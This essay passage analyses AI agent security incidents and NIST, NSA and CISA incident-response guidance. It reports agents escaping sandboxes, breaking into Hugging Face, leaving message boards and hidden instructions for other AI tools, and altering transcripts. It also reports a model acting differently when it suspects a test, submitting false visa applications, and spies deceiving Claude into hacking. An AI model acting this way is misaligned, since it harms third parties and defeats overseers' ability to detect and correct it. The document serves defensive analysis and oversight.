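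The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers better evidence for the opposing case. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives two recent examples of people attacking with AI's help. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June, investigators found that attackers had set up a laboratory of AI agents to make malicious software harder to detect. The agents collected attack techniques from published security research, tested them against different security products and reported the results.

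GAO also writes that hostile actors attack government and private systems thousands of times each day, with or without AI. The highest guess for stray agents is thousands of escapes over a whole summer. The two figures count different things, since most attacks presumably fail and most escapes probably did little harm, but the gap is very large.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

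The spies had built a program that used Claude for most of the work. A person entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The spies also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

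Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the person who reviewed its findings and approved the break-in needed two to ten minutes.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other machines and worked out what each one opened. People decided whether it could use them to enter particularly sensitive systems. In another example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. That took two to six hours, after which a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

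Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a pace no human team could match. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for this account and named no victims, but the account is unusually detailed about who decided what.

The people who ran Claude chose the targets, lied to the model about the purpose and approved each escalation, so this was not a control incident. Nobody at OpenAI made any such decision about Hugging Face.

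The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated now works this way, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can download software that does much the same. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, but people generally still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

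In another case, the group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and demanded a ransom. No well-documented incident without an attacker has done comparable damage. This is unsurprising, because criminals seek out valuable targets, while a stray agent reaches whatever systems it encounters during its task.

One detail in the same report supports the op-ed. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious use of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case in which somebody illicitly used a model's output to train another. Anthropic can see only its own customers, but this evidence suggests that its strongest hacking models have done more unauthorised hacking during tests than for criminals.

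The critics are probably right that people using AI to cause harm do more damage today than AI incidents with no attacker. But the op-ed claims only that such incidents are realistic, and it can make sense to prepare for them even if they do less damage.

### Schneier's three kinds of AI hacking

Bruce Schneier worries about stray agents for a reason beyond the harm they cause now. His August talk distinguished between people hacking AI (as in prompt injection), people hacking with AI (as in the espionage campaign), and AI hacking on its own (as in the July break-in). Schneier considers attacks on AI systems the least important of the three, but the commenters who wrote to NIST in March put prompt injection at the top of their list.

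He thinks that unprompted hacking is worse than hacking on instructions "because we might never know it happened". He starts by defining a hack broadly as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted, which includes tax loopholes. People can never state a goal completely, so any capable AI will sometimes find a solution that meets the goal as stated but defeats its purpose. A person asked to fetch a coffee knows without being told that they shouldn't snatch one from a stranger.

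One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to teach not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Anyone who looked only at the sensor readings would have thought the training had worked.

Schneier's larger example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. The cheat went undetected for years. Schneier suggests that an AI asked for engine software that maximises performance and passes the test might produce the same cheat, and that the programmers would be satisfied with the result. Some people at Volkswagen knew what they had done and could have confessed, but perhaps nobody would know about a cheat devised by an AI. He expects similar hacks of tax codes and financial regulations, which is why he calls unprompted hacking potentially the most destabilising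 kind.

The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it is mostly about events that nobody notices. It is also weaker for break-ins than for shortcuts, because the owner of a computer has good reason to look for intruders. Hugging Face found one in July. An agent that cheats inside its operator's systems may produce the result the operator hoped for, so the operator has less reason to look.

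In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) complains that reporters exaggerate by now calling almost any unintended AI behavior "hacking". He prefers "genie behavior" for cases where an AI completes a task in a way its user did not want. Counting incidents from headlines may therefore include trivial events and miss serious ones that nobody noticed.

### Whether tests predict ordinary use

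Most documented break-ins by agents happened during hacking tests. Break-ins are probably more common in these tests than in ordinary use, because the testers told the agents to hack something and removed filters that customers normally get.

Anthropic's search of its own records also suggests that serious cases are rare outside such tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The scan found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about, all in tests built by the same outside partner, and nothing else as serious. However, most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and an agent without a connection cannot break into a stranger's server even if it is inclined to.

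Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when outside customers use them than when Anthropic uses them internally. This claim covers only catastrophes, though, and a much smaller incident could still badly harm a business.

However, businesses use the same models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which organisations have to apply for, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If that model tends to push past obstacles, Fable's users get that tendency too, though with added filters.

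The filters check for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, so they may not help much with the incidents a business is most likely to have. An agent that deletes a database with a password its operator gave it doesn't need to hack anything, so a hacking filter may have nothing to detect. The Replit agent described earlier had no need to break in. An agent at work often starts with the credentials that an agent in a sandbox would usually have to find before it could do damage outside.

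Some evidence comes from real corporate networks. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an experiment by an Israeli startup. The startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for files that guide AI systems around a website. It found 8,265 of these files, and on 120 sites they pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

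The researchers registered a handful of those names and published packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, the server received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had been involved in the installations.

These agents were working inside companies, not in a hacking test. But the experiment shows carelessness rather than a tendency to break into things. A package can do harm only if somebody registers its name and puts harmful code there, and if a criminal did that, the incident would involve a hacker. The experiment does establish that agents in business use take consequential steps with real permissions and without adequate checks, which is a condition for many of the incidents the op-ed is about.

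### From 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent

The latest models overstep their limits much less often in tests. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, so weaker hacking skills do not explain its improvement.

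But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) examines these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

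A rough calculation shows how much suspicion it would take to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so as often as Mythos 5, in 39 per cent of scenarios. To bring the overall rate down to 3.1 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in about 92 per cent of scenarios:

(1 − 0.92) × 39% ≈ 3.1%

The 43 per cent figure is well below that, but it comes from different tests and covers only suspicion that affected a choice, so it can't settle the question. If suspicion explains part of the fall, the true rate is between the two figures.

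A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking a real person partly because it had persuaded itself that he was part of the exercise. Test results are hard to correct even roughly, because a model may behave unusually well if it thinks it is in a safety test and unusually recklessly if it thinks it is in a hacking game. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes.

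### A small rate and many tasks

Even 3.1 per cent is not a rate for ordinary work, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. In ordinary work, an agent has to come across an opening before it can use one. The expected number of incidents is therefore a product of three quantities:

expected incidents = number of tasks × share of tasks with an opening × chance that the agent uses it

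Tests provide some evidence about the last quantity, but nobody has published a good estimate of the share of tasks with an opening, such as a stray password or a badly configured server. The table below is a hypothetical calculation that assumes one task in 10,000 has an opening and uses the two Mythos rates for the chance that an agent takes advantage of it. The one-in-10,000 figure and the task numbers are invented.

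| Tasks in a year (hypothetical) | Openings | Incidents at 39% | Incidents at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, at one firm | 1 | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| 10 million, across many firms | 1,000 | 390 | 31 |
| 1 billion, across an economy | 100,000 | 39,000 | 3,100 |

At the lower rate, an agent strays about three times in a million tasks. How likely an incident is then depends on whose agents we count. The single firm has roughly a 3 per cent chance of an incident in a year, and its managers might reasonably worry more about stolen passwords. A company that supplies agents for a billion tasks a year should expect thousands of incidents.

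Growth in use can also cancel out better behaviour. Mythos 5.2 strayed about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, so if businesses gave agents thirteen times as many tasks, the agents would stray about as many times in total as before.

The result depends on the assumed frequency of openings. If one task in a million offers an opening, every count of openings and incidents in the table falls by a factor of 100. Ten million tasks would then produce about four incidents a year at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. Most incidents would probably be minor. For example, during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached, and Anthropic rated the severity as low. If one incident in 100 did serious damage, the 3,100 incidents in the last row would include 31 serious ones.

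The table also doesn't show how incidents cluster. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or as hundreds. When many agents run on the same model and share a server, a fault in one is likely to appear in others at about the same time. For the same average, incidents would then be fewer but larger.

### Why nobody has a reliable rate

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many incidents occurred and how many tasks the agents performed. Neither number is public. Operators miss some incidents and don't have to disclose the rest, and counts such as Cyera's don't include the total number of tasks.

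The rate of break-ins in Anthropic's records depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins among roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. Its wider scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, mostly because they showed signs of internet access. Four break-ins among those is about one in 2.3 million, and among all 481 million transcripts it is about one in 120 million. None of these is a rate for customers, because the transcripts come largely from testing and training.

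The reported rate also depends on the unit a company chooses, and a smaller unit gives a lower rate. Anthropic reported that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 took some unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If a task took 100 completions and the risk were the same each time, a rate of 0.01 per cent per completion would become about 1 per cent per task.

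Measuring the rate of a rare event also takes a very large sample. If a firm's agents complete *n* tasks without an incident, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 incident-free tasks, that limit is about three in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million incident-free tasks on the same model, and the firm would have to be sure of noticing any incident. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between July and November, so few firms could finish such a count before the model changed.

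Attacks by people are not measured much better. GAO took its two examples from industry reports, and the number of attacks in a day is weak evidence of how many succeed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total counts accounts rather than attacks and leaves out criminals who use other companies' models. The ratio of 832 to four therefore doesn't measure the relative danger of people and stray agents.

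Outsiders also cannot assume that a company has found all of its own cases. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and so learned of the company's fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

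## What defenders should do differently

Operators have to prepare for incidents without knowing how often they happen. At the May workshop, NIST asked whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI and whether AI incidents were "any different". It proposed updating its incident response practices for attacks on AI and writing recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

How much defenders need to change depends on whether they run the agent or were attacked by it. An operator whose own agent has strayed can read the agent's records, rewrite its instructions and switch it off, none of which is possible with a criminal. The firm that the agent broke into has to treat it as an ordinary intruder until someone tells the firm otherwise.

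### Ten practices in five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices mainly for the operator. They based the practices on NIST's general incident guide, SP 800-61, and its Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security goals that many organisations use to plan their defences. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest measure in ordinary security.

| Stage | Practice | Nearest ordinary measure |
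|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limiting what accounts and machines can reach |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Response plans and drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watching networks and accounts |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Protecting logs from intruders |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copying logs and affected disks |
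| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Isolating machines and revoking passwords |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuilding machines and closing the gap |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Telling customers and suppliers |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Reporting to police and regulators |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Warning other defenders |

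### Prepare

The agencies cite existing guidance for nine of the ten parts of their first practice, which suggests that most of it is not new. These nine include giving an agent only the access it needs, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a way to cut it off quickly. The exception is the advice to give the agent instructions that set out its task and any restrictions. This has no equivalent in defending against human attackers, because a security team can't give them instructions. AISI's replays suggest that such instructions matter, since one explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks.

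Some of the nine familiar measures have a new use. Companies already separate their machines so that an intruder can't move easily between them. The agencies apply the same idea to AI agents, which they say should communicate only through intended channels and work on single-use machines where possible. Either measure would have made the July message board harder to set up, because the agents left their notes on a server that outlasted each run.

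The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company could once put off fixing a flaw on an internal server that no outsider could reach, but such flaws are now more urgent because an agent may already have access to the internal network.

Before relying on these controls, operators should have both people and AI systems try to break them. The agencies would limit AI testing to settings where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, presumably because the attacking agent could itself cause a control incident.

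Second, the agencies recommend that organisations run drills, set criteria for recognising an incident, and provide a channel for outsiders to report that an agent is affecting them. Many firms already accept reports of flaws in their software, but an AI company also needs to hear from outsiders who think its agents are attacking them.

The idea of drills predates this summer. A year before the Hugging Face break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argued for emergency plans in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND. That paper covers potentially catastrophic failures of oversight. The agencies' category also includes much less serious incidents, so an operator can practise on events that are likely to happen.

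Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, gave the NIST workshop a list of preparations that would suit an ordinary business. A firm should catalogue the accounts and keys that its software uses, map where its data goes, and document how its AI systems fail. It should also decide in advance what it can isolate without stopping the business, and work out what it would lose by doing nothing. A firm that has never considered how to pay its suppliers without its invoice agent will probably hesitate to switch the agent off. Saul thinks the teams that respond well are those that did this governance work before an incident.

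### Detect

Security teams often look for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, such as a login from an unexpected country. An agent that misuses an account its operator gave it may show none of these signs.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by CISA, NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, had already described a similar problem (GovCIO Media covers it in *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*). In its example, a person with few permissions manipulates a trusted agent into doing something the person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, so the logs may look legitimate and delay detection, TechInformed reports. The logs would be just as misleading if nobody had manipulated the agent. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, which would at least let an investigator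 separate its actions from an employee's.

Defenders have long had to protect their monitors, because human intruders delete logs too. With agents, part of the record is text that the agent wrote. In July, some transcripts contained commands that differed from those the agents had run, so an operator needs a separate record from the machines to check the transcripts against.

Johnson says the agencies also recommend outside monitoring tools. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests, because there is so much data to review. Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone. The sentence he quotes is about testing controls, but the same reasoning applies to monitoring, since two similar models could miss the same thing.

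### Respond

An agent's operator has evidence that few investigators of ordinary break-ins get: the task it set, everything the agent read, and often the agent's written reasoning. It needs all of this to rule out a hidden hostile instruction. Single-use machines make agents easier to contain, but their logs can be lost when the operator discards them, unless it stores copies elsewhere. OpenAI erased evidence in a similar way when it rebuilt its package server.

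An operator can shut down the activity more easily than a victim, who can only block an intruder and wait to see whether it returns. The hard part is deciding to do so, as OpenAI's June alert showed. The agencies recommend a written, automatically enforced policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, so that tired staff don't have to decide whether a suspicious log entry justifies interrupting a test.

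### Recover

After an ordinary break-in, a company rebuilds its machines from clean copies and closes the gap that let the intruder in. When a model causes the incident, rebuilding the servers doesn't change the model. If it tends to look for ways around obstacles, it will do so in the new sandbox too. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board the day after the company's hacking tests resumed in July.

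This is why the agencies want operators to verify and strengthen containment before restarting. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to be informed of the risks and to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Involving executives makes sense because the staff who run a test usually want to finish it, but it works only if the executives hear about the warning signs.

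### Report

After a break-in, a company reports what somebody did to it, but the operator of an AI agent has to report what the agent did to others, who may not have noticed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives an example. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

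A State Department official said the agent had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems, so a security alarm would have had little to detect. The department depended on Anthropic to discover what had happened and tell it. Most people who receive a plausible but false message from an agent would also depend on someone else to discover the problem and tell them.

### An intruder of unknown origin

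Suppose a payroll company finds that someone used a leaked password to log in to its file server, ran thousands of commands, most of which failed, and copied a folder of client records. The speed suggests the intruder was software, but an AI agent would work just as fast whether a criminal was using it or it had strayed from a test.

The company disconnects the server from the network but leaves it running, so that the company can copy the memory and disk before rebuilding. It also revokes the password. Acting quickly is sensible whoever is responsible, and CISA called in December for faster containment of break-ins by AI agents, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

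The affected organization should preserve the connection logs, the exact commands and their times, the passwords the intruder used or could have read, and any programs, accounts or notes it left behind. Precise times are especially valuable because an AI company can match them against its agents' records. Staff should keep the notes away from the organization's AI assistants except in an isolated environment, since the agents in the UK incident left hidden instructions for such tools.

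A self-check for companies from SANS, a security training organisation, includes two more questions. The first is whether the company could switch to an AI system it controls if its model provider refused to handle material from the incident. This can happen because a filter against hacking may not distinguish a victim's analyst from an attacker. The second is whether the company could prove that nobody had altered its files, rather than just report that it had found no evidence of changes. A payroll company needs proof, because one changed bank account number could send someone's wages to a stranger. It can check its files against a clean backup.

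The company then contacts the police, its lawyers, its insurer, and any regulator or client it has a duty to tell. It also contacts the firm whose machines the connection came from. That firm may be another victim, because in July the agents relayed traffic through other people's accounts. The company also sends the large AI developers the times and addresses, but no client data, and asks whether any of their agents were active then. Until it gets an answer, it should describe the source as unidentified. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed whose agents were responsible.

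On Thursday an AI developer replies that the intruder was its own agent, which had left its test environment. The payroll company should verify this claim before relying on it, because a criminal could send the same message to make the company less careful. It can ask the sender for a detail it hasn't shared, such as the name of the copied folder.

If the claim holds up, the company has something that victims of crime rarely get: a cooperative party that can stop the intruder at its source. It should ask the developer to:

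- stop every agent that could have seen the password, not just the one that used it;
- preserve all of its records, and check them for a hostile instruction that would put a hacker back in the case;
- trace the client records, including any copies in logs, training data or places where other agents could read them;
- look for programs that the agent left running on other machines.

The investigators no longer need to prepare for a ransom demand or work out which gang was responsible. But the company still has to rebuild the server and change its passwords, because anyone could have used the leaked one. It probably still has to tell its clients, since somebody outside the company copied their records, whatever the motive. It can also give a better account of where the records went.

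The company should also keep its own evidence and write its own timeline. The developer holds the best records, but it may owe compensation and so has a reason to present them favourably.

### Whether established controls are enough

The security experts who spoke to Johnson think the industry already knows most of what it needs to do. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions, detect odd behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. He accepts that this makes agents somewhat less capable and slower, which he calls a familiar trade-off. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the break-ins seriously but complains that people use them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments".

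Existing practices are largely right for victims. In December, CISA advised that many of its longstanding practices remain critical against hackers who use AI agents (Geller, 2026, *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*). A firm can't tell those agents from stray ones at first, but the same defences work against both. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) already give civilian federal agencies standard steps for coordinating a response among the organisations affected.

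The case is less complete for operators. NIST, NSA and CISA write that control incidents raise considerations "beyond established cybersecurity best practice" because agents act autonomously and are nondeterministic, meaning they may act differently when given the same task twice. A sandbox that held in a hundred trials might fail in the next because the agent tried something new.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that existing response frameworks, including NIST's SP 800-61, do not adequately cover situations in which nobody can see why an AI made a decision or control its abnormal behaviour. It warns that an operator who can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than necessary.

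Stronger passwords at the State Department would not have stopped the agent from submitting the visa applications, because anyone may use the public form. An ordinary limit on which websites the agent could reach would have prevented them, but only Anthropic could have applied it.

Another dispute is about whether people could always switch off an advanced model. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that a deployed model could copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that there is "a zero chance" of this with Anthropic's most capable models. He said they need machines that exist essentially only in data centres.

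Tait's point is convincing about copies on ordinary computers, but it doesn't cover a copy inside the developer's own data centre. The agencies ask operators to watch for this by warning them about channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running it unmonitored. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, although nobody has reported that they ran a copy of a model there.

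### Detection and containment

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Operators need to detect a loss of control before they can contain it.

The record supports her claim that detection has been slow. AISI needed three days to notice its agents' activity, and Anthropic found the visa applications in late September, about four months after the first. Two of the guidance's ten practices tell operators to monitor their agents, but they do not provide a method that works on thousands of long transcripts.

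Verma's contrast is too sharp in one respect, because tight containment makes detection easier. A monitor can flag any connection from an agent that should have no internet access, but if the agent has legitimate access to the whole internet, the monitor has to judge whether each connection is suspicious. Better monitoring alone would not have fixed OpenAI's response to the June alert.

### What victims get from the guidance

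The agencies want operators to create a channel for outside reports, coordinate with affected parties, and inform the government and the public. These steps partly answer Parnes, who objects on behalf of victims.

But all of this is advice to the organisation whose agent caused the incident. The NSA's press release recommends the practices more widely, to "all organizations utilizing SI", but that still leaves out a wiki moderator or a payroll company that uses no AI. These victims can use general incident guidance, but it doesn't cover what to request from an AI company or how to check its answers. Parnes is right about this gap. NIST lists sharing incident information among its future work, so a later document may fill it.

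### What OpenAI changed

On November 18 OpenAI set out its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides them into three stages: research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

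OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is close to the US agencies' first recommended practice, and it removes the human decision that went wrong in June.

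The company also built a central system to track and stop every research job in which a model is producing output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is supposed to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself.

Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in an attack that lasted roughly two days, or about one every ten seconds. At that average pace, the agents would take three or four more actions before the system stopped them. The delay before somebody decides to intervene matters much more. 22 days passed between OpenAI's June alert and the alert that led it to investigate. Stopping the model also doesn't stop a program that an agent has already started on somebody else's server, so a victim still needs to search its own machines.

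For the longer term, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any further advanced training of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a company has to argue from evidence that a system is safe. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

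OpenAI chose these measures and can drop them. The US agencies recommend using external auditors, who could check whether the measures work. But critics cited by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of nonprofits and private research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established security firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins, while METR has more experience reading agents' reasoning, so a serious incident probably calls for both.

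### Voluntary advice and a mandate without penalties

The ten practices bind no one, so an operator that ignores all of them breaks no rule by doing so.

On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. A week later, the agencies published "Notify Government" as one of ten voluntary practices, so a company that read both documents could reasonably be unsure whether it had a duty to report.

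Congress has passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, but in September the rules to implement it were still pending and key details were uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The law is aimed at organisations that suffer incidents, such as a power company. If an AI developer's agent broke into that company, the company might have a clear legal duty to report the break-in before the developer had one.
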